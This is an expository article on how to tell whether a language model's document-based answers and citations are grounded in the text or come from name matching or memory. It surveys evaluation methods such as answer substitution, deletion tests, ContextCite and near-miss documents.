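# Entity matching in question answering over documents, and how to tell it from grounded answering

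## What a grounded answer is, and how matching names can imitate one

Question answering over documents means answering a question from a supplied text. Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, now do this in medicine, law and education, often attaching a citation so readers can check the answer. An answer is grounded when the supplied document supports it and the model used the document's content to produce it. Entity matching is a simpler procedure that often gives the same answer. An entity is a particular person, place, work or organisation that a text names. A model that matches entities treats a passage as relevant, or takes an answer from it, because the passage names the same entity as the question.

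Suppose a user asks "Who designed the Orrin Bridge?" and the system has one document, which consists of a single sentence, "Mara Voss designed the Orrin Bridge." The system replies "Mara Voss [1]", where [1] refers to the document. The answer is right, and the document states it. Three different processes could have produced that reply.

A model can arrive at the answer "Mara Voss" by three routes. The first is memory, meaning what the model learned in training. If the training text included an article on the bridge, the model can produce the name without using the supplied document, then cite the document because it happens to agree. The second is matching, in which the model finds "Orrin Bridge" in both the question and the document and takes the person's name next to it, without using the word "designed". The third is reading, in which the model finds the bridge in the document and also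 establishes that the sentence says Voss designed it.

Matching is easier to reason about as a toy program with exact rules, called the matcher. Given a "who" question, the matcher finds the first sentence that contains the question's entity and returns the first person named there. If no sentence contains the entity, or the sentence it finds names no person, the matcher abstains. It looks for the name as written in the question, ignoring capitalization, and cannot follow pronouns or descriptions. The matcher is cruder than any real language model, but it is useful because anyone can work out its output by hand and compare it with a model's.

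### Where the document and the citation come from

In practice, a question answering system has to find the relevant documents itself. Most such systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) describe in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* as a two-stage process. The system first retrieves documents that match the user's query, and the language model then uses them to generate an answer.

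BM25, a common retrieval method, ranks documents by the words they share with the query, so the passages that reach the model tend to name the question's entity whether or not they answer the question. In an example from the runs in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026), the question was who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. BM25 returned an article on the actor Heath Ledger, which contains the answer, and a plot summary of a Batman television episode featuring the Joker, which does not. The presence of the right name is therefore weak evidence that a passage answers the question.

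Some systems search for a source to cite only after the model has written its answer. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, since the search plays no part in producing the answer. Other systems have the model write citations as it answers. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) uses this method with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The prompt told the model to cite a relevant document with "[1]" and, if the document was irrelevant, to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. A model that followed these instructions would never cite a document for an answer it had drawn from memory, but "Mara Voss [1]" looks the same whether the model followed them or not.

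### The steps a reader should take

To say that matching falls short of reading, one needs an account of what reading involves. Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *QED*, supply one in the form of a scheme for explaining answers. An annotator selects one sentence that implies the answer, marks which expressions in the question and the sentence refer to the same thing (referential equality), and then confirms that what the sentence states about that thing entails what the question is about. Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, divide the work a little differently. Their reader interprets the question, identifies the relevant information through referential equality, and carries out whatever operation the question needs, such as comparing two dates. For a simple factual question the two accounts come to much the same list:

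1. Interpret the question: which entity it concerns, and which relation.
2. Find the same entity in the text.
3. Check that the text states that relation.

The matcher does only a small part of step 1, taking the entity's name from the question and using "who" as a sign that the answer should be a person. It does step 2 but not step 3.

In an example from Lamm and colleagues, the question is who wrote the film *Howl's Moving Castle*, and the passage opens by describing the film as "written and directed by Hayao Miyazaki". Apart from the Howl in the title, Miyazaki is the first person named in that sentence, so the matcher correctly returns him. Later sentences credit the original novel to Diana Wynne Jones and the film's production to Toshio Suzuki. If the question is changed to who produced the film, the matcher still returns Miyazaki instead of Suzuki. This defect doesn't show with the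 original question because the right name is also the nearest one.

Lamm and colleagues point out that a sentence would no longer answer the question if either the referential equality or the entailment failed. A process that tests only one of these conditions will therefore be right exactly as often as the other happens to hold.

Step 2 can itself be hard. In a random sample of 100 referential equalities from the *QED* data, only 12% were exact string matches between question and passage, ignoring capitalization. The questions used a proper name in 73 cases and the passages in 50; elsewhere the passages had pronouns, descriptions such as "the series", or nothing explicit at all. One passage gives the size of Michigan Stadium in the words "Its official capacity is 107,601." A reader has to connect "Its" with the stadium, and official capacity with the number of seats. Ray Choudhury and colleagues,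 however, report that referential equality was largely trivial in other datasets, since most entities had the same form in question and text. The likely reason is that the *QED* questions came from search users, whereas annotators for Quoref, one of the other datasets, wrote questions about a text in front of them and could reuse its names. Name matching is therefore likely to look better in tests that use questions written from the documents than it would with real users.

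Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested a program similar to the matcher on Quoref, a dataset whose questions are meant to require working out what pronouns and descriptions refer to. The program picked the context sentence that shared the most words with the question and extracted from it an entity of the type the question called for. It scored 21.5 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer that runs from 0 to 100. The smallest trained model in the study, a version of the early language model BERT, scored about 51, and the largest about 82. On SQuAD, a general reading-comprehension dataset, the program scored only 26.7. Such simple matching therefore cannot account for the performance of even weak models. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the small models had either a better but still imperfect strategy or more than one heuristic. A model might therefore match on some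 questions and read on others, which is harder to detect than matching on all of them.

It also leaves open what "reading" should mean for a machine. Ray Choudhury and colleagues find terms such as "reading comprehension" misleading for current systems. They prefer to ask whether a model relies on information that a competent human would also find relevant, and whether it keeps doing so on unfamiliar material. Reading in that sense means that the relation in the text helps determine the answer, without implying understanding or experience.

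People who check answers by eye don't reliably catch the wrong ones. Lamm and colleagues showed 354 untrained raters a mix of right and wrong answers, each highlighted in its passage, and told them that the system was wrong about half the time. The raters still marked roughly 71% of all the answers as correct, so they accepted many wrong ones. Highlighting which expressions in the question and passage referred to the same thing helped them catch modestly more errors.

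### Two meanings of "co-reference"

Entity matching is easy to confuse with coreference resolution, which in linguistics means working out which expressions in a text, including pronouns, refer to the same entity. Lamm and colleagues illustrate coreference with a two-sentence passage: "Simona Halep is a female tennis player. She won Wimbledon in 2019." To answer who won Wimbledon in 2019, a reader must trace "She" back to Halep. The matcher would find "Wimbledon" in the second sentence but no person's name, so it would abstain.

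Van Dort and Heuss use the phrase "entity co-reference matching" when the same name appears in the question and the document, which is much simpler than resolving references in the linguist's sense. In their example, the document is "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", the question is about the capital of Uganda, and the match is the name "Uganda", with no pronoun involved. They report that their model's decisions to cite rely heavily on such matching, but this is not evidence that the model can resolve references. "Entity matching" is the safer term for the repeated name.

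### Correct citations and faithful ones

A citation is correct when the cited document supports the statement it is attached to. Researchers usually test this with an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another. Wallat and colleagues argue that correctness is not enough, and define a stricter property, citation faithfulness, by three conditions:

1. The cited document is among those the system retrieved.
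2. The document supports the claim behind the statement.
3. The document causally affected that claim.

The second condition is correctness, so a citation can be correct without being faithful, but not the reverse. A model may attach its citation to a short string such as "Mara Voss", but the claim is that Mara Voss designed the Orrin Bridge. A document that merely contains her name doesn't support that claim.

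Post-rationalisation is the main way for a citation to meet the second condition but fail the third. The model answers from memory and then cites a document that seems to agree. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model is asked for the capital of Germany, and one document states that it is Berlin while another praises Berlin's night-life. If the model uses the first document to answer and cites it, the citation is faithful. If it already knew the answer from training and then cites the first document, it has post-rationalised, though the citation is correct. If it cites the night-life document because the word "Berlin" occurs there, it has post-rationalised and the citation is also incorrect. Readers can detect only this last case by checking the answer against the cited document, so Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation indirectly, by planting phrases from a model's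 answer in documents that did not support it.

The night-life citation also shows that a model can match names to pick its answer, as the matcher does, or take the answer from memory and match names only to pick the citation.

Set against these definitions, the three routes to "Mara Voss [1]" come out as follows.

| Route | Document supports the claim | Document caused the claim | Its word "designed" affected the answer |
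|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Yes | No | No |
| Matching | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reading | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, the matcher's citation meets all three conditions for faithfulness: the system retrieved the document, the document supports the claim, and the system would have given no answer without it. Yet the matcher never used the part of the sentence that makes the answer true. Citation faithfulness excludes answers from memory, as it was designed to, but it doesn't exclude matching, so a faithful citation is not enough to show that an answer is grounded in the full sense.

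More practical schemes have the same gap. *ProvenAI* (2026) separately scores whether the answer is correct, whether the cited titles agree with the expected sources, and whether removing a document from the context changes the answer or the citations. This is better than a single score, but the matcher would still get full marks on all three for the Orrin Bridge question.

### The parts of a language model

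The output does not show how the model reached its answer, so some researchers look inside the model. This approach is called mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Two kinds of component matter most here.

A language model splits text into words or pieces of words and keeps a list of numbers for each one, which it updates layer by layer. An attention head moves information from earlier words to the current one. It computes a "query" for the current word and a "key" for every word it can draw on, then takes the most information from the words whose keys best match the query. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer transforms the information at a single word position. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes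 attention heads as routing information between positions and MLP layers as processing and combining what arrives at each.

In the Orrin Bridge case, an attention head at the name in the question could draw information from the same name in the document, and an MLP layer could then process it. A query and a key can plausibly match easily on a repeated name. Reading the document would also need attention heads and MLP layers, but they would have to use information about "designed" as well. Finding a name-matching head in a model therefore does not show that the model only matches names.

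### Two separate questions

Wallat and colleagues concede that their definition is abstract and that no single test of faithfulness exists, so in practice an evaluator has to combine partial tests. It helps to sort these by the question they address: whether the answer came from memory or from the document, or, if it came from the document, whether the model read it or matched names. Evidence on one question is easily mistaken for evidence on the other. If "Mara Voss" is replaced with another name in the document, the matcher and a careful reader will both return the new name, while a model that answers from memory will not. If "designed" is replaced with "repainted" instead, the careful reader will decline to answer from the document, but the matcher will still return Mara Voss.

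## Checking whether the answer depends on the document at all

Memory is the easier explanation to test, because an answer that comes only from memory should stay the same whatever happens to the document. An evaluator can remove the document, edit it or delete part of it, then run the model again. If the answer doesn't change (a null result), it may have come from memory, but each test can also produce a null result for other reasons.

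### Asking without the document

To check whether an answer depends on the document, the evaluator gives the same model the same question without the document and requires the same form of answer. *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this with two prompts. The first includes the passage and an instruction to answer from it in a few words, and the second omits the passage and every mention of it. The evaluator then counts how often the two answers agree.

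If a model cannot name Mara Voss without the document, it probably did not answer from memory alone when it had the document, though a cue in the passage could conceivably have helped it recall her name. If it can name her without the document, memory was enough to produce the answer, but the document may still have contributed when it was present.

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) took 120 questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already answered without a passage, then supplied a passage that agreed with each answer. The model repeated its answer in 119 cases, but it would have done so whether it ignored the passages or used every one. The paper's title refers to this ambiguity.

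Checking whether the model saw the relevant text in training may not get round the problem, because such exposure can be hard to detect. Yu and colleagues looked for signs of it in the internal states of five small Pythia models, for which they had exact records of the training text. Their measure scored between 0.505 and 0.510, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models may still contain traces that the measure failed to detect.

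### Replacing the answer in the document

Answer substitution keeps the document but changes the answer it contains. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, automated the version that researchers still use. Their program took questions whose answers were named entities and replaced every occurrence of the answer in the passage with another entity, normally of the same type, leaving the question and the rest of the passage unchanged. In one example, a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917 is edited to replace Germany with Taiwan. A model that follows the edited passage should answer that the US fought Taiwan in the First World War.

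Longpre and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. They sorted its new replies into the original answer, the substitute and anything else, and computed a memorization ratio:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of replies that give the original answer and p_s the share that give the substitute. If 20 replies in 100 give the original, 50 give the substitute and 30 give something else, the ratio is 20/70, or about 0.29. The ratio leaves out the other 30 replies, so it can be low even if the edit often leads the model to give neither answer.

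The main model in that study was T5, an early text-generating model from Google. After training on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it rarely gave the substitute answer in more than half of cases, and it gave the original answer in up to 20%. After training on questions about news articles, the figure was up to 75%. The ratio also rose as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

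Those figures are old, but the problem has persisted in smaller models. Lee and colleagues tested six open models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, none of them near the 2026 frontier. The models averaged 76.0 F1 on Natural Questions with the original passages, but 56.9 on NQ-Swap, which has the same questions with substituted answers. Their accuracy was 63.6% on FaithEval, a multiple-choice test whose passages support answers contrary to common knowledge. When asked what would most likely form a fossil, for example, Qwen3-14B chose "a bone", although the passage gave minerals a pivotal role in fossilization and the expected answer was "a mineral".

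Telling the models to use only the passage, even where it contradicted what they had learned in training, raised the NQ-Swap score by just 3.4 points. Size alone did not solve the problem either. The six models averaged 67.5 across edited and ordinary passages, compared with 68.9 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 72.3 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The 19-point gap between original and edited passages may not come entirely from memory, because the edits also made some passages harder for people to answer from. When Longpre and colleagues had people mark the answer in samples of 80 to 100 passages, their choices matched the intended answer in 91% of original passages and 82% of passages with same-type substitutions.

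*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) applied the method on a much larger scale, producing 99,094 edited passages from SQuAD and TriviaQA. The program discarded about 43% of the original questions, mostly because it could not match the answer to a named entity. This kind of substitution therefore reveals little about questions that ask for a reason, a description, or a yes or no.

The published examples also show how an edit can go wrong. One changes the actor David Soul's birthplace from Chicago to an Indian city, so the passage reads "Amritsar, Illinois". A model that answers "Chicago" may be using the word "Illinois" rather than ignoring the passage. Another example is meant to replace the Maldives with Sri Lanka, but the edited passage as printed still names the Maldives, so a model that copied the name would appear to have answered from memory. An automated audit of 200 items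 found no leftover answers, but all 200 came from the SQuAD half of the data, and the Maldives example comes from the TriviaQA half.

Ju and colleagues claim that only a conflict between the passage and the model's memory can show whether the model used the passage or just happened to agree with it. Yu and colleagues accept that a conflict shows which source the model follows when the two disagree, but deny that it shows which source produced the original answer, when the two agreed. Suppose a model already knows that Mara Voss designed the Orrin Bridge. It still answers "Mara Voss" when the document is removed, but answers "Ilan Reck" when that name replaces hers in the document. The first result suggests that the model didn't need the document, and the second suggests that the document controls the answer. Both are correct, but neither establishes which source the model used in the original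 run.

Yu and colleagues also varied the passage in other ways. These are the answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 113 questions:

| Passage supplied | Answer from memory | Answer from the edited passage | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with memory | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Edited to conflict | 31.0% | 63.7% | 5.3% |
| Conflicting, paraphrased | 34.5% | 64.6% | 0.9% |
| Conflicting, shuffled | 60.2% | 31.9% | 8.0% |
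| Unrelated, similar length | 88.5% | 7.1% | 4.4% |

Unrelated text changed few answers, so the model was responding to what the conflicting passages contained. Shuffling a passage disrupts the statement that connects the new name to the question, yet the model still gave the new name half as often as it did with the text intact. Name matching would explain this, but so would an ability to partly reconstruct scrambled sentences, and 113 questions is a small sample.

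The rate also depends heavily on the test set. On ConflictQA, another collection of conflicting passages, the same model followed the passage 94% of the time.

### Deleting or masking what the model cited

When a system has retrieved several documents, the evaluator can delete the cited one and keep the rest. *ProvenAI* removes each document in turn and scores how much the output changes. This takes about eleven runs per question with ten documents, so *ProvenAI* omits the test from its full evaluation of 7,405 questions. In the one worked example, a cited document had little influence, while seven uncited documents changed the output. That contrast is weaker than it sounds because the cut-off for "influential" is normally the question's median score, so about half the documents exceed it by design.

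An unchanged answer is also weak evidence that the document had no influence. Deleting the document might reduce the probability of "Mara Voss" from 95% to 60% and still leave her as the model's answer. *ProvenAI* therefore treats a changed answer as evidence of influence, but does not treat an unchanged answer as evidence of no influence.

An answer that changes when the cited passage is deleted may not have depended on what that passage said. Deleting any passage shortens the input and moves the remaining text, which may be enough to alter some answers. The evaluator should therefore also delete an uncited passage of equal length and compare how many answers change in each case.

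Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) show why the comparison matters in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, a study of video models. They trained models of 2 to 3 billion parameters to support their answers by citing regions of a video, each a box on particular frames. They then blacked out the cited boxes and ran the models again. As a control, they blacked out boxes of the same size at random positions on the same frames. On CLEVRER, which consists of simple simulated scenes of moving objects, the cited boxes mattered, since blacking them out made 9.7% of correct answers wrong, compared with 4.5% for the control.

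On NExT-QA, which uses real videos, the difference almost disappeared. Masking the cited boxes changed the selected answer for 6 to 10% of questions, depending on the model, and the control changed it for 5 to 11%. This doesn't establish that the citations were irrelevant to the answers, because a citation typically covered two of the 16 frames the model received, while the entity it named was visible in 14 on average. When Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy masked the named entities wherever a detector found them in the 16 frames, the selected answer changed for 35 to 36% of questions in the two models they tested this way, against 19 to 22% for a control of the same size.

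Redundant evidence can make a used source look unused. If a question concerns a dog and the model looks at it in two frames, masking those frames leaves the dog visible in about a dozen others. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy acknowledge that their small difference could mean either that the models did not use the cited boxes, or that they used them and found the same content elsewhere when the boxes were gone. With the cited boxes blacked out, the models cited a different box on the same frame in 67 to 74% of steps, which favours the second explanation.

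The same thing can happen with text. If two retrieved documents both state that Voss designed the bridge and the cited one is deleted, the model can still get her name from the other. Deleting both would show that the answer depends on them, unless the model also knows it from training, which an evaluator cannot delete.

However, masking an entity everywhere has a drawback, because removing the dog from every frame also removes everything the dog does. The equivalent in text would be to delete every sentence that names the Orrin Bridge, and then the matcher would abstain as well.

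### Estimating which passages mattered

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete text in random combinations instead of one piece at a time. They look for the sources that caused a statement, whether or not those sources support it. The method has four steps:

1. Record the model's answer and split the documents into sources, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random selection of sentences and compute the probability that the model would still give the recorded answer. Repeat this, for instance, 32 times.
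3. Convert each probability p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which are easier to model because they have no upper or lower limit.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The weight of a sentence is its estimated influence.

Because ContextCite uses probabilities, it can detect an influence too small to change the answer. It also needs fewer runs than deleting each sentence separately. In one example, it used 32 runs for a text of 98 sentences. In tests on two small models, deleting the sentences it ranked highest generally reduced the probability of the answer at least as much as deleting those chosen by other methods. Ranking sentences by the model's attention weights worked nearly as well on one model but badly on the other.

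Random combinations also help when sentences are redundant. Suppose two sentences each state that Voss designed the bridge, and the model gives her name with probability 90% if either is present and 10% if neither is. Deleting only one sentence leaves the probability at 90%. Over random combinations, the probability is 90% when the first sentence is present and averages 50% when it is absent, because the second sentence is then also missing half the time. Each sentence therefore gets credit for 40 percentage points (ContextCite would do the averaging in log-odds). The credit shrinks as the number of copies grows, and with five such sentences each would get only 5 points.

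Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the method to find no influential source when an answer came from memory. It would also find none if the model had used the document but could have given the same answer without it.

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) proposes MIRAGE, a method that uses the model's internal calculations. For each token (a word or word piece) in the answer, MIRAGE compares the model's probabilities with and without the documents. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is the probability with the documents and q the probability without them. A large divergence means the token depends on the documents. MIRAGE then uses gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to small changes in each input, to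 find the document tokens that most affected the choice between this token and the one the model would have produced without the documents. It cites the documents that contain those tokens.

In a test across five languages, MIRAGE in its best setting agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of judgements, compared with 84.2% for an entailment model working from machine translations. But the annotators judged whether each document supported the answer, so this agreement does not establish that MIRAGE found the documents the model used. Like ContextCite, MIRAGE also has difficulty when the model can answer from memory. If the model would have written "Mara Voss" without the document, the divergence is small and MIRAGE may not cite the document, whether or not the model used it.

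Yu and colleagues used ContextCite scores to predict whether a model would follow the passage or its memory on 112 conflicts from NQ-Swap. Given one case of each kind, the scores would rank them correctly about 87% of the time. Measuring how much the model's internal state changed between an agreeing and a conflicting passage did better, at 96%, but it requires an edited copy of the passage, which ordinary users don't supply with their questions.

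### Why the matcher passes these tests

Edit the bridge document to read "Ilan Reck designed the Orrin Bridge", and the matcher returns "Ilan Reck". Its memorization ratio is zero, the best possible score. Neither the matcher nor the reader in this comparison has any prior knowledge of the bridge:

| Change | Model using only memory | Matcher | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mara Voss | Mara Voss | Mara Voss |
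| Remove the document | Mara Voss | Abstains | Abstains |
| Replace "Mara Voss" with "Ilan Reck" | Mara Voss | Ilan Reck | Ilan Reck |
| Add an irrelevant document, then delete it | Mara Voss | Mara Voss | Mara Voss |

The last two columns are identical. Substitution changes the answer but keeps the question's entity and the word "designed". The edited passage still answers the question, as the original did, so a process can answer correctly without checking the relation. Deletion removes the name and the relation together. Neither process produces a name without the sentence, so ContextCite would attribute the answer entirely to the sentence in both cases.

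Real test items have the same weakness. *Faithfulness-QA* includes a question about whom the Virgin Mary allegedly appeared to in Lourdes in 1858. The edited passage replaces Saint Bernadette Soubirous with "Kiyomori". A matcher that skipped names already in the question could return "Kiyomori" without using the word "appeared".

Scores on these tests can rise without any check that the passage connects the answer to the question. For example, Lee and colleagues' procedure keeps a short answer if its words occur in the passage. Otherwise it generates up to two replacements, using a method that favours words the passage makes more likely. With this procedure, the models followed the passages more often, and their average score on NQ-Swap rose from 56.9 to 65.2 F1.

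Training on substituted passages carries a similar risk, because a model could earn the same reward by learning to match entities as by learning to read. Longpre and colleagues did find that this training nearly eliminated memorized answers and improved F1 by 4 to 7% on unfamiliar data, and Ju and colleagues built their dataset largely for such training.

None of this shows that models pass substitution tests by matching alone. A program much like the matcher did badly on SQuAD, as the previous section described, so even weak models must do more than match. Passing a substitution test shows that the model used the document, but not that it read the relation. To test that, an evaluator needs documents that keep the question's entity but change what the text states about it.

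## Documents that name the right entity but do not answer the question

A near-miss document names the entity in the question but either does not answer the question or answers it in a way that name matching gets wrong. These documents are the central test for telling matching from reading, because the two give different results on them. In the table below, a model has to answer "Who designed the Orrin Bridge?" from one short document, but may abstain if the document gives no answer.

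| | Document | Matcher | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Mara Voss designed the Orrin Bridge. | Mara Voss | Mara Voss |
| (b) | Mara Voss designed the Tell Bridge. | Abstains | Abstains |
| (c) | Mara Voss opened the Orrin Bridge. | Mara Voss | Abstains |
| (d) | The Orrin Bridge stands by a mill. Ilan Reck designed it. | Abstains | Ilan Reck |
| (e) | Mara Voss opened the Orrin Bridge, which Ilan Reck designed. | Mara Voss | Ilan Reck |

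The matcher and the reader give the same result on (a), which answers the question, and on (b), which is about another bridge. Changing "designed" to "opened" in (c) makes their results differ, because the matcher doesn't use that word. In (d), the sentence that names the bridge doesn't name a person, so the matcher returns no answer, while the reader connects "it" to the bridge. In (e), the matcher returns the first person named, who is the wrong person.

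A total score would hide most of this. The matcher gets two of the five right, but so does a model that always abstains, because (b) and (c) contain no answer. The evaluator has to look at which documents a model fails on and how it responds to them. Answering "Mara Voss" to (e) suggests matching, whereas abstaining suggests caution or a failure to find the answer.

The five documents are designed to catch this matcher, but other shortcuts can pass some of them. A program that picked the person named nearest to "Orrin Bridge" would get (e) right, since only "which" stands between the bridge and Reck. Reversing the clauses, to "Ilan Reck designed the Orrin Bridge, which Mara Voss opened", would catch that program, but the original matcher would pass. A third program might look for a sentence containing both "Orrin Bridge" and "designed", then return the person named nearest to "designed".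 It would fail only (d). An evaluator could catch it with a single sentence, either "Mara Voss designed the lamps on the Orrin Bridge", where a reader would abstain, or "Mara Voss drew up the plans for the Orrin Bridge", where a reader would answer but the program would find no "designed".

Memory could also produce the answer "Mara Voss" to (c), without any entity matching, if the model had learned in training that Voss designed the bridge.

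### Altered passages and older models

Researchers were looking for shortcuts of this kind well before current language models. One suspected shortcut was entity type matching, in which a system works out what type of thing the question asks for and picks a name of that type from the passage. Ray Choudhury and colleagues give the example of a passage about the philosopher Leo Strauss and a question asking where the author of *Thoughts on Machiavelli* was born. A reader has to connect the book with Strauss, and Strauss with the "He" in "He was born in Germany". A system taking the shortcut could instead note that "where" calls for a place and pick the place nearest to the word "born".

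Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested systems by adding a misleading sentence to passages from SQuAD. They changed the names and numbers in the question, then turned the result into a statement with a false answer. The new sentence resembled the question but did not answer it. The average F1 of sixteen published systems fell from 75% to 36%.

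When the added sentence named a different entity, the systems it misled were using the other words it shared with the question. A strict name matcher would have ignored the sentence, as it ignores the Tell Bridge, so that result is not evidence of name matching.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested five BERT-family models for both kinds of failure by altering questions and passages. For coreference, they added a sentence to each of 100 Quoref items to make a new person the correct answer, leaving the old answer elsewhere in the passage. In one item, the composer Górecki mentions an aunt in Auschwitz, and the question asks for the last name of the person who had an aunt there. In the altered version, Górecki has a nephew named Mike Wazowski, and the nephew had the aunt.

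For comparison, they changed the question instead. "Which film came out earlier, *Blind Shaft* or *The Mask of Fu Manchu*?" became "Which film came out later", with the same passage. They then repeated this with comparison words that the models had not met in training. The scores are F1:

| Model | Coreference, original | Coreference, altered | Comparison, original | Comparison, reversed | Comparison, reversed with new wording |
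|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 92.0 | 70.7 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 77.2 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 50.8 | 98.9 | 93.1 | 68.7 |
| BERT-base | 82.5 | 39.2 | 98.4 | 91.8 | 58.1 |
| BERT-medium | 74.0 | 35.8 | 97.4 | 96.5 | 64.4 |
| BERT-small | 67.2 | 29.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 57.1 |

The comparison questions are closer to the bridge test, because the names stay the same and only the word that states the relation changes. A model that ignored "earlier" and "later" would name the same film both times and get the reversed question wrong. Four of the five models switched their answers almost perfectly, so they must have used the word. But they had learned to use it only narrowly. With unfamiliar wording, RoBERTa-large lost more than 20 points, and BERT-base did little better than choosing at random between the two names.

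The smallest model had apparently not learned even that much. It got exactly right 87% of the original questions that contained "earlier", "first" or "older", but only 28% of those that contained another comparison word. A model that mostly chose the earlier date, regardless of the question, would produce about that pattern. Those three words were also about twice as common in the training data as all the other comparison words combined.

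The coreference results are harder to interpret. All five models did much worse on the altered passages, and Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the models were not following the chain of references as a reader should. This does not show that the models were matching names instead. In the Wazowski passage, the nearest name before "an aunt in Auschwitz" is Wazowski's, so a program that used distance alone would have got the altered item right. A preference for the most frequently mentioned person would explain the errors better, and so might unfamiliarity, since the inserted sentences were unlike the training passages.

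Matching also did not explain why the models scored as well as they did. The word-overlap program described earlier, which scored 21.5 F1 on Quoref, was the best of four versions. Choosing the sentence by an automatic measure of similar meaning scored 20.4, choosing it by the longest sequence of words in common scored 17.2, and taking the first sentence scored 12.3. All four versions scored far below the weakest trained model.

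Ray Choudhury and colleagues also tried to check the models' reasoning without altering the text, by estimating how much each word had contributed to the answer. The two methods they used gave opposite trends. A gradient-based method agreed with the altered-passage results in 33.3% of coreference items for RoBERTa-large and 83.3% for BERT-small. A method that hid one word at a time agreed in 69.7% for RoBERTa-large and 33.3% for BERT-small. Because the methods differ this much, a highlighted "designed" would be poor evidence that a model had used the word, and changing it to "opened" is a more direct test.

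### Two entities with one name

The matcher assumes that a repeated name refers to the same entity. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) tested language models on cases where one name refers to different entities. They used Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the different things that share a name, to find pairs of documents on similar topics. A language model then wrote questions that the two documents in a pair answer differently. The dataset has 36,098 questions covering more than 100,000 entities.

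One question is when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. The documents cover both Felix Grundy, who served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy, who served from 1929 to 1930. The question does not specify which, so a complete answer gives both men and their dates. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, did this. Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, treated the two men as one, writing that Senator Grundy had served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838.

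Lee, Ye and Choi call this a merged answer. One would expect it from a system that gathered facts by name without checking whom they were about. The other categories are weaker evidence of this behavior. A model may give one man's dates without his full name (an ambiguous answer), cover only some of the entities properly (a partial answer), or give no answer. An ambiguous answer could still be useful if nearly everyone who asked the question meant the same person.

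Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 gave complete answers to 38% of questions and the small open model Mistral 7B to 33%. Adding two examples of complete answers raised these figures to 58% and 43%, so part of the original shortfall probably arose because the prompt didn't make clear that the task called for a list. This is less likely to explain the rest, because all the models did much better with only one relevant document. On a score from 0 to 1 that required both the answer and the full name, they got 0.70 to 0.80 with one document. With several, the best score was GPT-4's 0.473, which rose to 0.647 with the two examples.

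The score measures whether the right names and dates appear in the reply, but not whether each date is matched to the right name, so a reply that swapped the two Grundys' dates could get full marks. Lee, Ye and Choi note this problem and report no such case among 600 replies they inspected, but an evaluator who reuses the score should check again.

These models are also old, and a question written to fit several people is only one kind of ambiguity. In newer work, researchers have used some of the same documents but asked about a specific person.

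### True statements about the wrong thing

In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied passages that are true and on topic but do not apply to the question. Their dataset has 959 multiple-choice questions, each with an option for insufficient information. Suppose a question asks for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. The correct passage gives the figure for that date. A second passage gives the figure for 1 January 2016, which is true but does not answer the question. A third falsely gives the 2016 figure as the one for 2015, and so supports the same wrong answer as the second.

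Wang and colleagues tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and, for each model, counted only the questions it had answered correctly without a passage. The table shows how often the models chose the wrong answer supported by the passage, averaged over the six. The rows with two passages leave out the few questions that a model got wrong with the correct passage alone.

| Passages supplied | Chose that wrong answer |
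|---|---|
| True but inapplicable | 29.3% |
| False | 75.4% |
| True but inapplicable, plus the correct passage | 0.9% |
| False, plus the correct passage | 21.0% |

The true and false versions misled the models to different degrees. If the models had taken any plausible value from the passage, both versions would have misled them about equally, so the difference suggests that the stated date, place or person usually affected the answer. However, only the false passages contradict the correct answer, and Wang and colleagues note that their design cannot separate the effects of truth and applicability.

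The 29.3% does not measure name matching either. In 383 of the dataset's questions, the passage gives another time, in 384 it gives another place, and in 192 it concerns another entity of the same name. A matcher that searched for "California" would accept the passage with the wrong year but reject one about Nevada. Only accepting the wrong-year passage is comparable to accepting the document in which Mara Voss opened the bridge.

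Adding the correct passage nearly eliminated the errors caused by inapplicable ones. So if a test of a RAG system always includes the correct document, near-miss documents may look harmless. It is more revealing to test cases where retrieval has failed and the model has only a near-miss document.

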